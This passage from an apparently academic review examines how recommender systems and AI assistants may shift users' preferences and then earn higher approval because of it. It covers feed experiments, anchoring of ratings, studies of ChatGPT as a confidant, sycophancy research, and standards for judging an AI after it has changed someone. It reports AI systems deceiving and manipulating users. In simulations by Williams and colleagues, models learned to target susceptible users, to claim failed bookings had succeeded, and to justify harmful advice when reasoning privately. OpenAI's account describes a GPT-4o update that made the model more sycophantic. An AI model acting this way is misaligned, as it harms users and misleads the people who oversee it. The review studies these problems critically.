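Researchers have since altered the feeds of real users and surveyed them afterwards. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

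Turning the algorithm on changed opinions: among people who had been on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. An index of all the questions on policy and current news moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, and engagement rose by 0.14. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions. Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization (how much more warmly they feel toward their own party than toward the other). In a statement from the University of St.Gallen, the researchers suggest that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take more than several weeks to change.

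The proposed explanation for the asymmetry is that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. This is plausible, but users had chosen their own starting feeds, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways. The explanation also implies that switching a system off doesn't recreate the no-AI baseline. Someone who turned off the recommender and saw no change would be wrong to conclude that it had never influenced anyone.

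*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other ways of ranking posts could reduce polarization. A browser extension reordered, replaced or added posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers assigned 9,386 people to one of five new rankers or to a control group. One ranker promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another added news from credible and politically varied outlets.

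Together, the rankers lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points. Piccardi and colleagues had found a similarly small effect, 2.1 points, after ten days of reranking feeds on X. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.32 more on X, and reported slightly worse experiences overall. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and the researchers expect the effect would be larger if a platform adopted such rankers.

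*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) tested something like the random recommender on real users. It replaced the profiles that an algorithm used to personalize their feeds with random ones drawn from a region around the average user's profile, so the treated feeds resembled an average person's feed. Users with ordinary tastes saw little difference, while those most interested in toxic content saw the largest drop in exposure to it. If a checker uses such a feed as the baseline for natural change, it will be comparing each user's preferences to the majority's tastes, and it will judge people with unusual interests most harshly.

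Clicks on a topic can also fall because the platform shows it less, without any change in the user's preferences. In the choice model above, the chance of a click depends on how common an item is in the slate as well as on how much the user likes it. If someone likes politics and sport equally and the platform cuts politics from half of their feed to a tenth, its share of their clicks also falls from half to a tenth, even though their interests are the same.

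In earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, gave some users a chronological feed. This substantially changed the political content they saw and lowered their engagement, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. Related experiments that limited reshared posts or showed less content from like-minded sources also found no effect on polarization.

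These null results count against the idea that a feed quickly changes its users' politics, but they shouldn't be given too much weight, for two reasons. First, the experiments removed something from people who had already spent years with the algorithm, as did the half of Gauthier and colleagues' study that found no effect. Second, the algorithm can still influence users after their feed is changed. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that recommendations may have shaped whom a person follows, and that a chronological feed still contains posts that friends found through the algorithm and shared, so the control condition is partly treated.

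These surveys also measured attitudes such as people's views of Ukraine's president, not the standard by which people judge their feeds, which is what a checker wants to know. The experiments show that ranking can move some attitudes a little, which makes a shift in the reference standard more credible, but they didn't estimate anything like D.

### Ratings that move without tastes

A recommender can also shift the ratings people give, even though asking for ratings seems a more direct way to measure their preferences. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) reports three laboratory experiments in which people saw a predicted rating before giving their own. In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a situation comedy. Some were shown a made-up prediction that they would rate it 4.5 out of 5, and others a made-up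 prediction of 1.5. Those shown the high prediction gave the episode 3.48 on average, those shown the low one gave it 2.78, and people who saw no prediction gave it 3.22.

The second experiment raised or lowered a real recommender's predictions by 1.5 points for 197 people, and their ratings again moved in the same direction. In the third, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings rose or fell by about 0.35 points for every point the researchers added to or took from a prediction. This effect makes the recommender look more accurate than it is. If it predicts 4 for a joke that someone would have rated 3, that person gives about 3.35 after seeing the prediction, and the recorded error is 0.65 instead of 1.

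*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* was published in a journal in 2013, and its results leave room for a less dramatic answer to the question in its title. In the comedy experiment, the prediction had the same effect whether people saw it before or after the episode. A prediction shown afterward can't have made the episode more enjoyable to watch, so Adomavicius and colleagues suggest that it influences people while they are working out their answer. The effect nearly vanished when the researchers described the system as an early test version, so it wasn't a reflex.

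A rating can shift when the underlying taste has not, so comparing ratings from before and after a recommender's launch may measure the influence of the predicted ratings shown on screen. This bias is hard to correct later. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) reports that adjusting the ratings by algorithm afterwards worked badly, probably because the predictions' influence differs across users and items. It recommends avoiding the bias when collecting ratings, and the simplest way to do that is to hide the prediction until the user has answered.

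### Users who steer the system

Clicks are an imperfect measure of preferences because users know they affect what the system recommends. People skip a video they would enjoy to avoid being shown more like it. Their clicks may therefore change because they are trying to control the recommendations, even if what they want has not changed.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models recommendation as a game in which users commit to a way of responding and an algorithm that maximizes engagement adapts to it. In one example, a listener wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. She decides deliberately whether to start listening, but impulse determines how long she continues. Suppose she plays ten songs on average when she accepts the singer and four when she accepts calm music. If she always accepts both,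 the algorithm will keep offering the singer. To get it to offer calm music instead, she has to accept the singer less than 40% of the time, so that offering the singer leads to fewer than four songs on average.

Every time she refuses, she misses a song she would have enjoyed, so the tactic is worthwhile only if she cares enough about later recommendations. Shirali proves that users who look further ahead than a critical horizon can steer the algorithm toward what they want, while the others end up behaving in ways that serve the algorithm's objective. The required horizon can be long, but a way to signal disinterest that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, shortens it considerably. The result is theoretical, although Shirali cites other researchers' experiments in which users did behave strategically.

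In this model, people's interests stay fixed throughout a session, whichever side wins. A listener who gives in and one who holds out want the same thing but leave very different records. This is a problem for the 2022 method, whose choice model treats each click as a sign of what the user likes at that moment. It would wrongly infer that the strategic listener had stopped liking the singer. Accurate click predictions might not reveal the mistake, because a consistent strategy is as predictable as a consistent preference.

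An evaluator could test whether people's preferences have changed or they were only training the app by offering them the same items outside the feed, after making clear that their answers won't affect future recommendations. A listener who rejected a singer only to train the app would then have no reason to refuse the singer. The question also has to specify the occasion, since the listener may want calm music at her desk and the singer in the evening, and a record that mixes the two could look like a change in preference.

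## Measuring preference shifts and caused approval in AI assistants

Researchers studying AI assistants have better evidence of what users want than clicks, because users say what they want in their own words and researchers can ask them the same question before and after weeks of use. But an assistant also has more ways to influence users than a recommender does, because it can comfort them, argue with them and agree with them. Researchers have measured changes in what users want and, mostly in separate studies, whether such influence earns an assistant better ratings.

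### A month of talking to ChatGPT

The clearest evidence of changed preferences comes from a 28-day experiment run with OpenAI and reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with a chatbot, a person or both.

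Among the 981 people analyzed, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Both changes are small by conventional standards, at 0.12 standard deviations, but they were concentrated in two of the three groups.

| Assigned topic | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
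| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

In the non-personal group, answers hardly changed over a month of daily chatbot use and repeated surveys. Compared with this group, personal conversations raised the share choosing AI by 12.8 percentage points and lowered the share choosing a human by 8.8 points. After adjusting for starting preferences, the odds of choosing AI were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and the odds of choosing a human were a little over half as high. The open-ended group also moved toward AI, but its move away from humans was too small to distinguish from chance.

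Every group used ChatGPT, so the experiment has no true no-AI baseline. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 61% are missing from the analysis, mostly because they dropped out, skipped tasks or surveys, or used the chatbot too little. Among those who remained, 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group already chose AI on the first day. Random assignment would seldom leave a gap that wide in groups of this size. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to leave the personal group, and adjusting for starting preferences may not fully correct for that. The study also asked people whom they would choose but did not record whom they actually turned to.

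Shi and colleagues also ran two laboratory experiments. Their analysis of the conversations covers 944 people. The paper's total of 1,951 laboratory participants also includes people who took a survey without any conversation and people who only acted as listeners. Each of the 944 recalled a recent emotional experience and chose to discuss it with either an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text chat, regardless of that choice. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

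Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again. Going by their counts, the human partners seem to have contributed at least as much to the difference between the two groups after the chat. Before it, 67.7% of the people who then talked to an AI had chosen AI, as had 62.2% of those who then talked to a person. Afterward, the share choosing AI was 2.4 percentage points higher in the first group and 16.7 points lower in the second. This comparison is rough, because the first question was about one particular experience and the second was about the future. Even so, the experiment can't separate the effect of talking to an AI from the effect of talking to a sympathetic stranger, because it had no group that skipped the conversation.

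### Learning about a service or losing a standard

A shift toward AI could simply mean that people have learned something. In the laboratory experiments, people who talked to an AI raised their rating of its emotional support by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale. Afterward, those who had wanted a human rated the AI's support about as highly as those who had chosen AI had rated it beforehand. Someone who expects a chatbot to be cold, tries one and finds it warm has a good reason to use it again. She still wants the same things from a confidant but has changed her mind about who can provide them.

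If she instead came to care less about whether a confidant knows her, disagrees with her or needs her in return, her standard itself would have changed. Shi and colleagues asked participants how much emotional support, freedom from judgment, advice and confidentiality mattered to them, but only before the conversation. If they had asked again afterwards, they could have begun to distinguish a changed belief about AI from a changed standard for confidants.

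The longer study has some hints about how a standard might change. Participants whose chatbots validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end, with nearly double the odds for each standard deviation increase in validation. Those whose chatbots expressed empathy more often had lower odds of choosing a human. These are correlations, and people who bring more troubles to a chatbot will receive more comfort from it whether or not the comfort changes them. Still, someone who gets used to a partner that is always available and nearly always validating might start to find friends disappointing.

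A person can also correctly predict how her next conversation with an AI will go but misjudge how relying on it will affect her over the next few years. After a month of pleasant chats, she knows that the AI is a good listener but not whether relying on it will leave her with fewer friends. Shi and colleagues leave the effects on relationships and well-being to future work. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, a 2025 trial by Luettgau and colleagues, gives some reason not to treat people's willingness to rely on an assistant as proof that it benefits them.

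The laboratory experiments also showed that people can rate similar behavior differently. A language model scored the AI's messages as equally empathetic whether or not the participant had chosen to talk to an AI, but participants who had chosen AI rated it as more empathetic and were more satisfied with it. On most measures, the AI outscored human partners only among participants who had chosen AI.

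Together, these results resemble the loop in which a system changes the standard it is judged by and then benefits from the change. Talking to an AI makes people more inclined to choose AI, and people who choose AI rate it higher for the same behavior. But the second result compares people who made different choices, and those who chose AI may always have been easier for it to please. Nobody has yet shown that people who come to prefer AI by talking to an assistant then rate it as generously as people who liked AI from the start.

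### Five days of relationship advice

If ratings rise over time, the assistant may have become better at serving its users, or the users may have changed. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that helps distinguish these explanations. The researchers asked 992 people to talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a survey, and the third's had no personal information and no memory of previous days.

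Across all three groups, participants' ratings of how close they felt to the chatbot rose by about 0.15 points per session, and their ratings of its competence and usefulness each rose by 0.14. Personalization made no detectable difference to these trends. The third group is the most informative because its chatbot couldn't learn what suited a particular user. People may have learned to ask it better questions, grown fond of it or begun to use the rating scale differently, or the later topics may have suited it better. The rise can't be due to dissatisfied people leaving, since the analysis includes only those who finished. Participants also didn't just rate everything more generously, since their ratings of how appropriate the responses were didn't rise.

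After the study, participants also found it more acceptable for people to share intimate information with AI systems (up 0.74 points), seek friendship from chatbots (0.47), seek care from them (0.45) and ask them for advice (0.17). These questions come closer to measuring a reference standard than ratings of a single conversation do. But every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show how far the answers would have changed without one.

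Personalization sometimes reduced the assistant's influence, though many people expect it to do the opposite. Both personalized groups ended up less favorable than the third group to asking chatbots for advice. On the first day, they were also less willing to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.34 points in the memory group and 0.39 in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant may seem intrusive if it appears to know someone too soon. That could explain the survey group's reaction but fits the memory group poorly, since its chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers also note that both personalized chatbots had extra instructions, which may have caused the difference.

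People's comfort with asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice fell in the memory group and in the group without personalization, but not in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues relate this to a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which repeated exposure to sycophantic advice lowered people's satisfaction with their human relationships. Learning that an assistant is good would not easily explain an effect like that. An assistant can become more attractive by being better than people expected or by making the alternatives seem worse, and asking people which they prefer doesn't distinguish between the two.

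### When people are shown their old preferences

In PRISM-X, by contrast, 92% of participants still endorsed preference statements they had written in 2023, even though chatbots had changed a great deal since then and many people had begun using them daily. This could be taken as evidence that people's standards are quite stable.

The method makes the figure hard to interpret because people who are shown their own words may agree with them to appear consistent. The old statement may also influence their answer, much as a predicted rating influences the rating that follows it. Many reasonable statements are also easy to endorse. Someone who once wrote that an AI should be honest and helpful will probably still agree, even if they now count constant reassurance as help.

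Researchers could check this by asking people to write a new statement before they see their old one, then having judges who don't know which came first compare the two. They could also mix in statements by other participants. A 92% endorsement rate for people's own statements would be weak evidence of stability if they also endorsed 85% of the strangers' statements, but much stronger evidence if they endorsed only 40%. Even then, a stable general statement would be compatible with the shifts that Shi and colleagues found, because someone can keep the same stated ideal of a good listener while changing their mind about who fits it.

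### Why people approve of agreement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known experiments on approval of sycophantic assistants in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received sycophantic responses about a conflict with someone else became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those responses higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

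Because the researchers assigned the responses at random, the sycophancy caused both the change in people's judgment and the higher ratings. This doesn't show that the change in judgment caused the higher ratings. People may have liked the response from its first sentence because it took their side, in which case the model was exploiting a standard they already had. Or the response may have persuaded them that they were right, and they then judged it accurate. Both probably happen. To tell these apart, researchers could ask people beforehand which kind of response they would want, or have them rate responses about someone else's quarrel before and after the conversation.

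### What users approve of in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar patterns in ordinary use. They analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025, using other Claude models to classify them so that no person had to read private chats. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, which means that a conversation could lead users to believe false things, hand their moral judgments over to the assistant or let it take actions that ought to express their own values.

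Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false belief, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software. In the conversations that risked false beliefs, the assistant more often confirmed what users already suspected, for example that their family or the government was watching them. Users then built on its answer. The assistant seldom invented facts.

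The classifications are approximate. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's severity ratings came within one level of a human's. But with only four levels, a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level on all but the severe ones. The estimates are more useful for comparing risk between subjects than for giving exact rates.

To study approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. This held for all three kinds of potential and across subjects. A developer who trains on user ratings therefore can't count on them to discourage such conversations.

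Part of the difference may come from how the researchers defined the cases. Under their instructions for classifying value judgments, a user's acceptance of the assistant's verdicts is a sign of severity, and pushback can lower the severity rating. Users who argue with an assistant are probably less likely to give it a thumbs-up, so this definition will tend to select conversations with high approval. The approval ratings also came only from users who chose to leave them, and they applied to whole conversations. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious response.

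This problem is more serious for the smaller set of conversations in which the transcript suggests that harm occurred. Approval was again above average where users had taken on false beliefs, but well below average where the assistant had distorted their value judgments or actions. These ratings could suggest, but do not establish, that people notice when an assistant leads them away from their values but not when it misleads them about facts.

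The classification rules don't support that conclusion. They count a value judgment as distorted only if the user adopted a value from the assistant and later expressed regret, discomfort or disavowal because of its influence. Suppose an assistant leads 100 people to adopt a value they would have rejected before. Ninety are content and give a thumbs-up, while ten regret it and give a thumbs-down. The rules count only those ten, so the recorded approval rate is zero, although 90% approved. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the signs of distorted values and actions often include regret, and that this explains the lower ratings.

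For false beliefs, the rules instead favor conversations in which the user is likely to approve of the assistant. The classifier can count a conversation if the user declares that a false claim has convinced them, and one of the examples is a user thanking the assistant for opening their eyes. Regret can also qualify a conversation, but most of the users in these cases kept believing the false claim. So for both beliefs and values, the user's attitude toward the assistant helped decide which conversations counted, and the researchers then measured that attitude through the ratings.

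In a fairer test, judges would decide whether the assistant had misled the user before seeing the user's reaction or rating. That would work for factual claims, which the judges could check. It would be much harder for values, because an outsider reading a single conversation can't tell a sincere change of mind from a change the user would reject on reflection. The absence of regret doesn't settle this either, because the change itself may have caused the user to approve of it.

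### What training does with approval

If users approve of flattery and false reassurance, training on their approval may teach a model to supply more of both. This happened in 2024 simulations by Williams and colleagues, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model, learned to target the 2% of users who rewarded harmful encouragement. The researchers repeatedly trained it on the conversations its users had liked most and least, and harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds.

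One of their settings comes close to a self-ratifying endorsement. A simulated user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and asks for advice. If the user tries it, the simulation has them enjoy it, and they tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks and nudge users toward trying it. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic because they wrote the user's later satisfaction into the simulation.

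One way they tried to prevent the behavior was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. In the flight-booking setting, this stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter was worse at recognizing attempts to change what users wanted than at recognizing lies. In the therapy setting, the filter recognized the most harmful conversations, but borderline ones got through, and the model still learned from them to encourage harmful behavior.

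Another method mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's scores on the standard safety tests, but those tests often missed the manipulation. Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either, because when the researchers let it reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

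These experiments used simulated users and models that are now old, so they are weak evidence of how often current assistants behave this way. The effect appeared in more than one model, including Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers didn't run the experiments on real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. Williams and colleagues cite a study from about the same time by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. Those evaluators ended up with false beliefs, but the study didn't test whether their preferences changed.

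On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had been validating users' doubts, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

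According to the same account, the update did well on standard evaluations, and the few users who tried it in a trial release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results and had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. User approval had helped to shape the model and then counted as evidence that it was ready for release. However, OpenAI had changed several things at once, and nobody outside the company can say how much of the problem came from the thumbs data. The episode shows that training on approval can produce flattery in a real product, but the model was public for only a few days, so it's unclear whether the flattery changed what users wanted.

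Developers don't usually train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Many first train a preference model to predict which responses people favor, then use its predictions as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. They used 360 artificial conversations chosen to lead an assistant to take over the user's judgment. They generated 32 responses to each and checked whether picking the ones the preference model scored highest would make disempowering responses more or less common. It made little difference. This is less worrying than the users' ratings suggested, but it also means the reward did little to discourage the behavior. The model that graded responses for disempowerment was inconsistent, and the prompts don't represent ordinary use.

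### Sorting the evidence

The findings differ in how directly they bear on real assistants and their users.

| Finding | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Weeks of personal conversation shift people's stated choice of confidant toward AI | Shown in the field by Shi and colleagues, in a randomized experiment without a no-AI group |
| Users give above-average approval to conversations with disempowerment potential | Observed in the field by Sharma and colleagues, with definitions that partly favor agreement |
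| Adding users' ratings to the training reward can make a product more sycophantic | Seen in the field once, in OpenAI's account of an update that changed several things |
| Training on approval can teach a model to target a small minority of susceptible users | Shown in simulation by Williams and colleagues |
| Filtering the training data can replace lies with attempts to change what users want | Shown in simulation by Williams and colleagues |
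| An assistant changes a real user's standard and gets a better rating because of it | Not yet tested |

The last row describes a complete self-ratifying endorsement. To test for one, researchers would have to measure people's standards separately from their opinion of the assistant. They could ask people to rate a fixed set of sample responses, including flattering, blunt and cautious ones, then randomly assign them to use an assistant or go without one. Several weeks later, both groups would rate the same samples again. If only the people who used the assistant rated its style of response more highly than before, the assistant had probably changed how they judge. The researchers could then check whether the people whose ratings changed most were also the ones who had come to approve of the assistant most.

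## Choosing the standard to judge by after a preference has shifted

When people change their minds for reasons unrelated to an AI system, a checker can usually judge the system by what they want now. If the system may have caused the change, that standard could reward it for changing them, as it did in Bob's case. The checker must then choose another reference standard, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight. Real-time, final and myopic reward all rely on the ratings of a person whom the system may already have changed. The other five either take the ratings from somewhere else or limit what the system may do to the person. In the formulas for these five, R_θ(t) is the score a person in state of mind θ gives to step t.

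### The wishes the person started with

The checker could use only the person's state of mind before the system acted, θ₀:

U_initial = Σ R_θ₀(t)

The best argument for judging by the earlier preferences is that the person who held them gave the instructions and agreed to use the system. By this standard, the assistant that soothed Alice did badly, because the Alice who asked for help with her diet would reject the result. The system also can't raise its score by making her easier to please, since her later ratings don't count.

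The main objection to judging by a person's initial preferences is lock-in. The term comes from debates about advanced AI fixing the values of whole societies, and Carroll and colleagues apply it to a single person. They imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers record the initial wishes of a user called Charlie, then train it to satisfy them. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Updating the record periodically might not help, because the chatbot may have kept Charlie from changing, and he would give the same answers again.

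A system can also lock in a preference by preventing the experiences that would change it. In a cooking video game that Carroll and colleagues discuss, a robot works with a human player who at first enjoys delivering finished dishes but doesn't care about delivering onions. Delivering a single onion would raise the player's weight on onions from 0 to ½ and make the player want to spend less time on dishes. A robot that serves the player's initial tastes therefore has a reason to prevent that delivery, even when it would improve the game score.

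Serving someone's first wishes can also turn them into a person who hates the result. The philosopher Derek Parfit described such a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Carroll and colleagues adapt it. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he will dislike it. By his initial wishes, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would then rate every step at −10. In similar cases, the later ratings can be arbitrarily low.

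A defender of the initial standard could answer that Derek accepted unhappiness in advance. But he accepted it for the sake of an ambition he no longer has.

The same thing can happen with more ordinary wishes. In another of the paper's examples, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one and rates his situation at −1. His assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three units and therefore drinks two. He would originally have rated that outcome at 0, meaning that he got what he wanted, but now that he is anxious he rates it at −5.

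### The wishes the person would have had anyway

Another option is to judge each step by the states of mind the person would probably have been in by then without the system. Carroll and colleagues call this natural shifts reward:

U_natural = Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(t)

The formula weights each state of mind by its probability under the no-AI baseline. Suppose that without the assistant, Alice would have a 40% chance of relaxing about her diet by next month. The health-minded Alice rates a burger at −5, and the relaxed Alice rates it at +5. The burger then scores 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 5 = −1. The assistant can't raise this score by soothing her, because the 40% is her chance of relaxing without it.

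This standard leaves room for people to change their minds, so it avoids the worst of the lock-in problem. But it gives a system no credit for helping someone develop in a way they wouldn't have alone. If a tutor gets a bored student to love mathematics, the standard still uses the bored student's ratings.

The natural shifts standard also fails in Derek's case. Without the AI, he would go on wanting to be a poet, so the standard judges by his initial wishes and favors pushing him into a life he will dislike. In the clickbait example from Carroll and colleagues, inaction means showing ordinary news. A user who had seen only ordinary news would still trust a sensational headline and rate it highly. The standard uses this trusting user's ratings at every step, so it favors clickbait even after the real user has become disillusioned.

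### Present wishes with all influence forbidden

A checker could instead accept the person's present ratings, on condition that the system has not influenced them:

maximize Σ R_θt(t), subject to P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

The condition, which is the reverse of the test for influence, requires each possible sequence of states of mind, ξ^θ, to be as likely with the system as without it. If it holds, the person's approval can't be a product of the system's influence, so the checker can take it at face value. The condition also forbids the system to prevent a natural change of mind, so this standard avoids lock-in.

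Hardly any useful actions meet the condition. Suppose Alice has a 10% chance of changing her mind about her diet this month, and an honest answer to a question about cholesterol would raise that to 11%. The condition forbids the assistant from answering, even if she asked to help her decide whether to change her mind.

### How good a standard the no-AI baseline is

Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, suggested a softer version of this limit as a stopgap in *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024). He wanted to penalize an AI system for manipulating people but didn't know how to define how manipulation differs from good counsel. So he proposed penalizing the system for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been had the system done nothing. He acknowledged that this would discourage even conversations about the history of philosophy, which might change people in ways they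 would welcome on reflection.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI with brain-like motivations, objected in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that Harms had understated the problem. Even true information can change what a person wants, so Harms's proposal would also penalize a system that only told people the truth.

Harms replied in the comments that he meant terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, as opposed to plans for getting them. The system could tell him that a store was closed, which would change his plan to go there but not his values. It should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then added a note to his post saying his objection might be overstated. He still thought the proposal wouldn't help with his own work, because he had no good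 idea how to train a brain-like system to respect such an abstract distinction.

The reply makes the stopgap more workable, since much of what an assistant tells people only affects their plans. But a story about pigs can also be true, and it can be hard to tell what it has changed. If someone reads about pig farming and gives up pork, they may have come to care more about pigs, or they may always have cared about animal suffering and only now learned that pigs suffer. Harms's rule would penalize the system only in the first case, though the person behaves the same way in both.

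Harms also made an exception that let the system tell the stories about pigs if it needed them to counteract some other pressure and bring him closer to the values he would have had without the system. This follows from penalizing distance from the baseline. But the baseline can also produce lock-in, because a system whose earlier conduct has changed someone can reduce its penalty by persuading them to change back, even if they are glad of the change and have good reasons for it.

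A deeper problem is that preferences can be bad for a person even when no AI has influenced them. Kanwal and Tran review work in public health that treats the desire to smoke as a product of addiction and misinformation, and so as a legitimate target for intervention. They also cite feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take some preferences about work, care and risk at face value, because unequal power has shaped them. An assistant that helps a smoker lose the desire for cigarettes and one that talks a non-smoker into starting both move a person away from the no-AI baseline. A checker can use the baseline to detect both changes, but not to tell which one was harmful.

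### Choosing one state of mind to trust

Someone could also decide which state of mind, θ*, gives the right answers and use it throughout:

U_privileged = Σ R_θ*(t)

Privileging one standard is sensible when there is little doubt about whom to trust. If a man orders something while drunk and regrets it the next morning, few people would judge the shop by how pleased he was that night. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with a privileged standard that leads to good conduct, but they worry that choosing one is hard in complex settings. Privileging a standard also doesn't guarantee that the person ends up in the trusted state of mind, because a system that goes by the ambitious Derek's preferences will turn him into the unhappy Derek.

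The checker also cannot determine the right choice from the model alone. Diana, whom an AI trainer can nudge to work out, has the same payoffs as Bob. Many people would trust Diana after the nudge has energized her, but not Bob after he has watched the conspiracy videos. If they are right, any rule that considers only the possible states, the transitions between them and the scores gets one of the two cases wrong, because it has to treat them alike. Carroll and colleagues largely accept the objection that the model must have left out whatever makes the cases different, but they doubt that developers could find and record everything that matters.

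### What the person would want on reflection

Idealized reflection is a way to choose θ* without just picking the preferences one likes best. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that AI should serve what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. He was writing about humanity as a whole, but the idea can also apply to one person. A checker would ask what Alice would want if she fully understood her health, her enjoyment of food and what the assistant had done to her.

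This standard explains why wishes based on false beliefs should count for less, and unlike the no-AI baseline, it allows for a change in preferences to be an improvement. Byrnes considers using it to distinguish manipulation from counsel. A system would be manipulating a person if it pushed them away from the conclusions they would reach with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection, and counseling them if it pushed them toward those conclusions.

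No one can collect ratings from an idealized person. Carroll and colleagues see two ways to approximate those ratings, and both look unpromising. Developers could put a real person in an ideal state of mind and ask, but some versions of the ideal require the person to know everything. Or they could infer the ratings from the person's ordinary, flawed choices, which requires a correct account of the flaws. Without one, a program that watches a weak chess player lose may infer that the player wants to lose. Researchers have shown that, in general, behavior alone isn't enough to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

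Even unlimited knowledge might not help, because reflection may have no single result. Byrnes raises this doubt, citing the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's work on idealized values. A commenter on Byrnes's post gives the example of a person whose concern for cats and dogs is shaped by a series of experiences, each with half the effect of the one before. If a moving encounter with a cat comes first, it shifts her ½ toward cats, and an equally moving encounter with a dog then shifts her back by ¼, leaving her ¼ closer to cats. If she meets the dog first, she ends up ¼ closer to dogs. She has the same two experiences either way, so knowing more doesn't settle which result is her idealized preference.

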